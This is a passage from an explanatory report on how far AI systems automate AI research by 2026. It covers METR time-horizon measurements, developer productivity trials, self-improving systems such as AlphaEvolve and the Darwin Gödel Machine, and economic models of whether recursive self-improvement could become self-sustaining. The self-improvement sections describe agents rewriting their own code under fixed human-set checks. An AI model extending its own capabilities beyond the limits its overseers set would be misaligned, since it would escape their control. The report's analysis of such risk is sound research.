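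AI also still struggles with long, messy jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a real task can be, in human working time, for AI to complete it 80% of the time. His central estimates are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, while an extrapolation from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours, 133 times the OpenAI figure. Even a gap a tenth as large would be a serious shortfall, but its size is uncertain because his benchmark figure is a reconstruction and critics told him that some of the real tasks may have been impossible.

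Missing a predicted date is not evidence of a ceiling, though. Simon and Newell's prediction about chess was 29 years too early, but computers still became far better than people at the game.

### What would count as finding a ceiling

The failed ceilings discredit the reasons people gave for them. After AlphaGo and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nobody can rely on the argument that machines lack the intuition for Go or the originality for mathematics. But people usually propose ceilings just above what AI can already do, and those are the most likely to fall. A long list of broken ceilings is therefore weak evidence about whether a much higher one exists, since progress would look the same with or without it until AI got close.

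Tests with a maximum score also make it harder to tell whether AI has reached a ceiling. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes an estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people about 12 hours. Because the model was close to the test's maximum score, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test might not have shown whether the next model was five times better or no better.

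Shrinking gains on open-ended tasks, despite rising compute and research effort, would be better evidence of a ceiling. Suppose each new model has ten times the compute of the last, and engineers use each one to look for ways to cut the cost of making a battery. If successive models find further savings of 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5%, the battery may simply be nearing its lowest possible cost. If the same pattern appeared in drug design, software and logistics, across several developers and more than one kind of model, a general ceiling would be by far the best explanation.

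If developers had stopped adding compute, a slowdown in AI progress would point to a shortage of chips or money rather than a ceiling on capability. Steady gains that each require ten times as much compute as the last aren't a ceiling either, although funders will eventually refuse to pay for the next gain.

A proof, like the one for the 9/4 exponent, is better still, but such proofs exist only for precisely defined mathematical tasks. For general capability, the only evidence is the trend. Todd reports that AI has improved faster since 2024 than before, so progress had not begun to slow by October 2026, though many of his measures are tests with a maximum score of 100%.

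## How much AI research do AI systems already do?

By late 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at Anthropic and running experiments at both Anthropic and OpenAI. People still chose most of the research questions and decided which large models to build.

An AI research project has roughly five steps. Suppose a team suspects that a model would learn faster if it saw easy examples first. Someone has to choose this question over others, write code to test it, train small models with and without the change, judge whether the difference is real, and decide whether to use the method in a model that is very expensive to train. AI's share of the work varies greatly between steps.

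Most of the figures come from the companies that build the systems. In *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that sceptics suspect a business strategy, because Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public only days before it published its June figures.

### Writing the code

In their Anthropic essay, Favaro and Clark report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026. That share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run programs.

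The typical engineer also added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this increase in quantity almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A 500-line program is no more useful than a 100-line program that does the same job, and engineers now build tools they wouldn't have bothered with before.

A third figure is the success rate on the most open-ended coding problems. Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of these sessions in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. But another copy of Claude classified the sessions as successes or failures, and the mix of problems engineers gave Claude may have changed.

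Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI found its agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a finished model for its users.

People still tell the agents what to build, and they check much of the result. At Anthropic this checking has become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can read it. The company now also has an automated reviewer, which it calculated would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website.

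### Running experiments

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

In November, OpenAI published more detailed measurements in a second paper, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which covers how researchers spend their time and how much code and how many experiments they produce. According to Udinmwen, agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, which involve watching for signs that something has gone wrong as a model trains.

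The "intern" seems less impressive given the November figures. A system that fails more than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks may sometimes finish a job that lasts days, but nobody could leave it to do such a job unsupervised. Naam's estimate of 12 minutes for real tasks at OpenAI is based on the same data but requires an 80% success rate.

OpenAI's agents already run for more hours than its researchers work. 机器之心's *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026), a Chinese account of the September data, reports 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in the research department in mid-August. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the researchers'. An agent workday is eight hours of running time, including any time spent stuck on a bug, so the ratio doesn't measure output. The total also includes agents that other agents started.

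Some researchers use agents far more than others. In August the median researcher used about $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 worth. Udinmwen reports that the figure for top users had reached $23,000 by November.

### Choosing questions, judging results and scaling up

In April 2026, Anthropic let AI agents run a research project almost from start to finish. The agents investigated whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers.

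Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of roughly $18,000. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents had a clear measure of progress. They also had about ten times as many working hours as the two researchers, assuming the researchers worked normal weeks. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic releases.

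Anthropic also ran a smaller test of judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's actual next step. It chose the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026.

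Anthropic had picked those moments because the researcher had made a mistake, which favoured the AI. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. In an equal mix of the two kinds, the April model would do better than the researcher about 42% of the time, though nobody knows the actual mix in ordinary research.

AI has done worse without a clear target. In July 2026, researchers from six universities and the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents with a $3,000 budget had failed an open-ended AI research assignment (Buntz, 2026, *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*).

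At OpenAI, people set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. They may keep deciding whether to scale up even if AI becomes good at it, because a large training run can occupy a company's computers for months and someone has to be accountable for what it produces.

### METR's tests of AI and skilled people

METR, a nonprofit, measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared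 with about an hour for the best model of March 2025 on METR's earlier tasks.

A 27-hour horizon means a model has a 50% chance of finishing a job that would take a skilled person more than three working days. It doesn't mean AI does half of such work at any company. When the model fails, a person has to notice the failure and then repair the work or start again.

METR needed the new tasks because it was running out of hard ones. It had enlarged its previous set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

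The statistician William Fithian analysed that set in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early growth in time horizons somewhat less impressive. It matters less for recent growth, because above 30 minutes difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length.

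Kinniment and colleagues also compared models with skilled people, and the models usually matched or beat them on coding and optimisation tasks, such as making a program run faster. The models did much worse when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, which is part of AI research. METR's staff considered none of the resulting tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

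One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding, works best where a computer can check the answer quickly. But models were also improving on METR's hard-to-score tasks.

### Trials of developers' productivity

A model can do well on a test without saving anyone time. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to check whether AI saved time for 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The trial covered 246 tasks, according to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025).

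METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) summarises a study in which developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save about 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved about 20%.

METR (2026) announced data from a second trial the following February, and this time AI seemed to help. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. The true benefit was probably larger, because many developers left out tasks they had become unwilling to do without AI, and those were probably the tasks where it helped most.

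Neither trial is a good guide to research at Anthropic or OpenAI in late 2026, because the models were much weaker and the developers weren't doing AI research. But the first trial is a good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate their own speed-up.

Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI. Favaro and Clark think the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, as weak evidence because of its sample size and framing.

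### Systems that improve part of their own machinery

Anthropic tests how much each new Claude model can speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and each version has to pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

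These are speed-ups of one small program that started with a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training. People also set the goal and the checks, and the test doesn't use the faster code to develop the next Claude, so it doesn't show recursive self-improvement.

Google DeepMind closed a similar loop in 2025 with AlphaEvolve, a system that uses the company's Gemini models to improve computer programs:

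1. People supply a program and an automatic way to score it.
2. Gemini proposes changes to the program.
3. A computer runs each new version and scores it.
4. AlphaEvolve saves the best versions and shows some of them to Gemini as a starting point for the next round.

AlphaEvolve made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AI therefore helped build its successor, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and Gemini didn't change while AlphaEvolve was running.

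The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers from the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI introduced the same year, changes more of itself. It starts as a simple coding agent, meaning a language model plus software that lets it read and edit files and run commands. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, examines tasks the agent failed, and proposes a change to the agent's software, which the agent then makes by rewriting its own code. If the new version still works, the system tests it and adds it to the archive, where it can be used to produce later versions.

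After 80 rounds of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the best agent fixed 50% of a set of real software bugs, compared with 20% for the first agent. It had gained better tools for viewing and editing files, and it had begun to try several solutions and pick the best. The researchers kept the language model fixed, along with the tests and the rule for choosing which agents to modify, so the system could improve only how its agents used the model.

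### Why most of the code isn't most of the research

AlphaEvolve's result shows how a large gain in one part of a job can be a small gain overall. If a 23% speed-up saved only 1% of total training time, the code it sped up must have taken about 5% of that time originally.

The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI can speed up 80 of them. If AI makes that part ten times faster, the project takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, which is about 3.6 times as fast. If AI does that part instantly, the project still takes 20 days. When a fifth of the work can't go any faster, the whole can go at most five times faster. In general,

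overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

where f is the share of the original time that AI can speed up and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share AI can speed up | That part twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 1.7 times | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 1.9 times | 6.9 times | 20 times |

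How much AI speeds up research depends on how much of researchers' time it saves, not on the share of code it writes. If researchers used to spend 40% of their time writing code, an AI system that wrote all of it instantly would make them only 1.7 times as fast, because the meetings, experiments and decisions that filled the other 60% would take as long as before.

The calculation assumes that people keep working in the same way. A team that can test only one idea a month has to choose it carefully. If testing takes much less work, the team can try fifty ideas and keep the best, so it needs less of the judgement that AI lacks. Favaro and Clark make the related argument that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But if teams run many more experiments, compute could become the bottleneck.

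### How much faster is Anthropic improving its models?

The share of code or tasks done by AI cannot establish how fast research is moving, so METR tried to measure the pace of progress directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

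Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's analysis of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers.

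AI may not have caused all of this speed-up in results. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Unreleased models also matter a great deal. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that public models alone could show a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

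In August, Anthropic publicly reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the report. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

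If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better algorithms and more compute. If each used to supply half of it, and compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally in finding those algorithms, tripling the pace of algorithmic improvement through labour alone takes 3^2 = 9 times as much labour.

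Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, allows for uncertainty and estimates four to nine times. She then raises this to about ten because the easiest ideas have already been found. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, but developers in METR's first trial got this kind of guess wrong. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on how much labour matters compared with compute. Tripling the pace would take about 5 times as much labour if labour had two thirds of the weight, and 27 times as much if it had one third.

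## Do improvements feed back strongly enough to sustain themselves?

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this doesn't show whether progress will keep speeding up. AI could double the pace once and then help a little less with each new model, in which case progress would slow again as ideas got harder to find. Anthropic is also buying far more computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. An acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue with no growth in hardware or human staff, and no leading company will stop buying chips to test this. Economists therefore try to estimate each link in the feedback loop separately.

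### The condition

Cunningham and colleagues measure each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. For example, if 1% more advertising raises a shop's sales by 0.3%, the elasticity is 0.3. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if

r × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

- r is the returns to research, the ratio λ/β in the growth model described earlier.
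- ε(R,C) is the percentage rise in research effort, R, when AI capability, C, rises by 1%. Research effort combines human researchers, AI researchers and compute for experiments.
- ε(C,A) is the percentage rise in capability when algorithmic efficiency, A, rises by 1%.

Suppose the three numbers are 1.2, 0.5 and 1.5. A 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 1.5%, which raises research effort by 0.75%, which eventually raises efficiency by another 0.9%. The product is 0.9, so each gain leads to a smaller one, and growth slows if outside inputs stay fixed. If ε(R,C) were 0.6, research effort would rise by 0.9% and efficiency by a further 1.08%, and growth would speed up.

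In the earlier model, where AI does all the research, the last two numbers multiply to 1, so only the returns to research matter. The longer condition also covers the period when people still do some of the research.

### Where the 15% and 9% come from

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale that combines many test scores. A tenfold increase in training compute has gone with about 15 more points on it. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, which makes ε(C,A) about 6.5 in their units. For the returns to research they use 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The condition becomes

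1 × ε(R,C) × 6.5 > 1

so ε(R,C) has to be above 0.15. In other words, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%. One point is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Nobody has measured how much one point adds to researchers' productivity. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They assume AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, the figure Anthropic's staff reported in the survey described in the previous section. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. At 15% a point, staff would have become more than nine times as productive.

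With 9%, the three numbers multiply to just under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop probably isn't self-sustaining yet, though it seems to be getting stronger.

Like other self-reports, the fourfold figure is probably too high. The staff were also rating Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. It is also unclear how much a staff speed-up accelerates research as a whole. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a staff speed-up about ten times what it had observed, or roughly fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that it would take only about fivefold, and adds that a model from the AI Futures Project would imply about eightfold. Because these estimates differ so much, even a perfect measurement of staff productivity would leave ε(R,C) uncertain.

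But an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, the average would still be 9%, but the last four points would have added about 19% each, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

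They also suggest a way to estimate ε(R,C) from spending. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, ε(R,C) should equal the share spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number that measures how valuable it is to improve AI researchers relative to adding more of them. Existing estimates of that number run from 0.15 to 0.3. Even at the high estimate, ε(R,C) would reach 0.15 only if AI researchers took up half the research budget, and at the low estimate they would have to take up all of it. This suggests the loop is still well short of the threshold, but the estimates rest on a 2023 study of much older models.

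A test of AI agents also gives some reason to doubt that extra AI labour keeps producing gains. METR researchers asked agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors could add another 1% for roughly $2,500 of labour. The agents' results came from a single run, and they are better evidence about buying extra work from one model than about what a better model could do.

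In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The gap between 9% and 15% is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

### How fast are algorithms improving?

The 15% threshold depends heavily on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Anson Ho, who co-wrote the study behind that estimate, wrote for Epoch AI in February 2026 that his best guess was now about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. His figure includes gains from better training data and post-training, which the older estimate left out.

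If research inputs still triple each year, the threshold changes as follows:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.6 | 24% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |
| 50 times | 3.6 | 4% |

With Ho's best guess, the 9% estimate would exceed the threshold, and the same calculation would imply that acceleration is already self-sustaining. This is a good reason not to rely on the original conclusion.

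It isn't a good reason to accept the opposite one, because Ho doubts that these estimates measure what they seem to. OpenAI released GPT-2 almost six years before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, V3 should have needed about a million times less compute than GPT-2 for the same result, yet the two models' designs aren't very different. Ho thinks much of the gain came from better data, and some from a few changes that help large models more than small ones.

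Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the importance of scale in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing key inventions from small models and retraining them. Earlier researchers had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales. Much of the rest seems to depend on how much compute developers use. According to Ho, switching from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, made training 6.3 times as efficient at one small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute.

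If a single invention becomes more useful as companies buy more chips, researchers can mistake its growing benefit for a series of new inventions. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the apparent gains would have been much smaller without growth in compute. AI researchers working with a fixed amount of compute might therefore achieve far less than past trends suggest.

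The experiments used very little compute, however, and Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude to reach the largest models of the period. Cunningham and colleagues offer another reason for doubt, which is that developers looked for methods that work well at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they or their AI systems would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Nobody knows how many such methods exist.

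After looking into the evidence, Ho thought a software-driven intelligence explosion was less likely than he had previously believed, but still possible.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

The usual growth model adds up research labour as if all researchers were interchangeable. This implies that enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and instead divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do. He uses "capability" for the share of tasks that AI can do, and "efficiency" for how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

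Neither broad automation nor plentiful computing power is enough without the other. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and AI can do half of their tasks. With Tadepalli's central values, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output only about sixfold, because people would still have to do the other half. Now suppose AI can do almost every task, but the company's computers can run the equivalent of only 1,000 researchers. Output can at most double, because the labour supply has only doubled.

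For an explosion, Tadepalli needs the returns on both efficiency and capability to be above 1. The return on efficiency is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research labour. He estimates that AI does about 2.5 times as much work per unit of compute each year, and that staff numbers at leading companies grow about 2.4-fold. In logarithms, this gives

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The return on capability uses METR's time horizons:

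(k × s × h) / ((1 − σ) × g) = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86)

which is 3.45 with unrounded inputs.

- h is the growth rate of time horizons, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023.
- s is the share of that growth that came from software, as opposed to larger training runs.
- k describes how research work divides between short and long tasks. At 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.
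- σ is how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. It is 0 if every task is indispensable.
- g is the growth rate of research labour.

Both estimates are above 1, but their 95% intervals are wide (0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability). Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, and both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges reflect the spread of published estimates and the model may be wrong.

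The return on efficiency was lower than the return on capability in 80% of the simulations. Using METR's more recent estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months would raise the return on capability from 3.45 to about 4.1 but leave the return on efficiency unchanged. The rapid growth in time horizons may therefore be weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion than the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance, which gets much less attention.

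The efficiency figure is an average of four very different estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on how fast the price of getting a fixed score on a science test from open-weight models has fallen, adjusted for cheaper hardware. That estimate alone would give a return of 1.36. Another estimate, which counts only the part of past algorithmic progress that didn't depend on scale, would give about 0.1. Tadepalli also measures research inputs by staff numbers. If he counted compute for experiments as well, as he does at the top of his range, the return on efficiency would be 0.8, and this condition for an explosion would not be met.

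The capability figure of 3.45 is also uncertain. Tadepalli estimated k from 96 tasks, only 15 of which took people more than four hours and none more than 18.5 hours. Including tasks of one to four hours in the fit lowers k to 0.52. If every research task were also indispensable, the return on capability would be about 0.5.

### Why the two papers disagree

The two papers have similar figures for the returns to research (one uses 1 and the other finds 1.07), but they address different questions about AI's contribution. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the loop is strong enough now, based on what staff say about their productivity. Tadepalli estimates whether it would eventually become strong enough if AI kept taking over tasks at the rate that time horizons suggest. Doubling AI's contribution makes little difference while AI supplies only a small part of research labour, but it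 makes a far bigger difference once AI does most of the work. The loop could therefore be too weak today and still lead to an explosion later.

The papers also combine their numbers differently. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three elasticities, so a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. In Tadepalli's model, the lower return determines the outcome, so even extremely fast progress in capability can't make up for slow progress in efficiency. His approach makes better use of historical data, but it depends on assumptions about tasks that nobody has tested in a real laboratory. It also assumes that people always keep some tasks, so it can't describe what would happen if AI took over research completely.

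### Can labour replace compute?

Tadepalli leaves compute for experiments out of his main model, though he calls it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Whether a shortage of compute would stop an explosion depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If companies use 2% more compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the elasticity is 2. Labour and compute can replace each other fairly well when the elasticity is above 1, but when it is below 1, a shortage of either eventually holds up the work, as in the earlier example where unlimited labour could only double progress.

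In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58 when they counted all research compute as one input, because compute had become much cheaper relative to staff and companies had responded by using much more of it per employee.

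They then assumed that useful experiments must grow with the largest models. Under that assumption, the cost of each experiment had risen faster than wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments. Data from the same companies and years therefore support opposite conclusions about whether an explosion is plausible.

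Whitfill and Wu's data aren't enough to decide between the two. They had no figures for research compute at each company, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. A constant error in that ratio wouldn't matter much, because the method depends on changes over time. But if the ratio has changed, both results could be wrong, especially the second. The first result is also less stable than they suggest. It drops from 2.58 to 0.89 when the price of compute is calculated differently, which they call qualitatively similar even though the result moves from above 1 to below 1.

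### Faster AI research without a faster economy

Even a self-sustaining loop might produce only the narrow acceleration mentioned earlier. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the loop needs feedback into research only from the abilities that help AI find better algorithms, not from those that raise economic output.

If each doubling of algorithmic efficiency made AI 20% better at optimising code, each doubling could arrive sooner than the last. But if the same doublings added 20%, then 10%, then 5% to AI's original ability to manage a building project, and the gains kept halving, that ability would improve by only about 40% in total, however fast the doublings came. The gains could shrink like this if AI needed data about building sites that better programming could not supply.

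There is some evidence that self-improvement is strongest where a program or formal proof can check the answer, and weakest where a model has to judge its own work. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in published research. One study they cite had nine language models revise their own literary translations. A model can't reliably make a translation more accurate if it can't tell whether it is accurate, and the revisions mostly improved style and fluency, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original.

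The effect on the economy has been small so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

A narrow acceleration would also do less to strengthen a slower loop, in which revenue from AI pays for more chips and data. If customers had little new to buy, investors' money could sustain that loop only for a while. A narrow acceleration could still be dangerous, because AI could become far better at cyberattacks without improving much at most other work. An AI system working only on narrow problems might also discover a way to learn from far less data, which could quickly improve its broader abilities.

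### What companies could publish

AI companies already have, or could collect, most of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, preferably at several scales, which would show how fast algorithms are improving. They also want to know how research budgets are divided between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Outsiders have almost no data on the last of these. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, but it gave no starting figure, so the share could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

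Tadepalli's calculations suggest that the most useful thing to know would be how much less compute a leading model needs each year to do a fixed set of tasks equally well. Knowing this exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, while knowing all the other inputs exactly would remove 24%.

Companies have begun to publish some of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Campbell (2026) reported the 26 percent figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic calculated it by dividing its research into 378 kinds of task, weighting them by staff time and rating how far AI had automated each. But it published only the totals,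 so Tadepalli couldn't use the list to check his estimate of which tasks AI takes over next.

More statistics of this kind might not settle the question. METR saw a great deal of Anthropic's private evidence and reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Experiments would be easier to interpret. A company could give randomly chosen research teams an older model for a few weeks and compare their progress with that of the other teams, which would measure ε(R,C) far better than a staff survey. The two models would have to be several points apart on the index, because the effect of a single point would probably be too small to detect.

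Companies could also test whether labour can replace compute by giving teams randomly varied amounts of both. This would be expensive with human researchers and cheaper with AI ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an even cheaper method, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If managers expected 10% more progress from doubling researchers alone but 100% more from doubling both, labour would be a poor substitute for compute. These answers would only be guesses, and no company has published any.

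## Is self-improvement still a long-term risk, and what does caution require?

Dan Weld accepted the logic of Capability Caution in 2017 but disliked its tone. He told Conn that it seemed to imply an immediate danger of superhuman AI. He was much more worried about job losses and about terrorists who misuse AI.

His objection can be made stronger. If a parliamentary committee has time for four hearings on AI each year and spends two on runaway machines, it has only two left for fraud, surveillance and unemployment, which already have victims. Companies may also find distant dangers convenient, because a company can support strict rules for systems nobody has built while opposing rules for the systems it sells.

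Early worry may also achieve little, and Anthropic's chief executive partly agrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument applies even more strongly to 2017, when models were weaker.

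But a committee can hold more hearings, and many precautions help with both near-term and long-term dangers. Better security for a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, keeps the model away from both Weld's terrorist and a reckless rival. In 2023, a California committee recommended that the state renew its 2018 endorsement of the Asilomar principles because of problems such as facial recognition and social media. The long-term principles therefore don't seem to have crowded out nearer concerns there.

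Some preparation also takes years. In the Anthropic essay, Favaro and Clark point out that countries needed decades to build the infrastructure and trust behind agreements such as the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. If it takes eight years to develop a way to verify that rivals have stopped training, and the danger becomes obvious three years in advance, people who wait until then to start will finish five years too late. Amodei's remark about bacteria doesn't apply to this work, since negotiators can discuss inspections without a capable model to study.

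Weld was also objecting to an implied date, and by 2026 the companies building the systems were giving dates of their own.

### How near is it?

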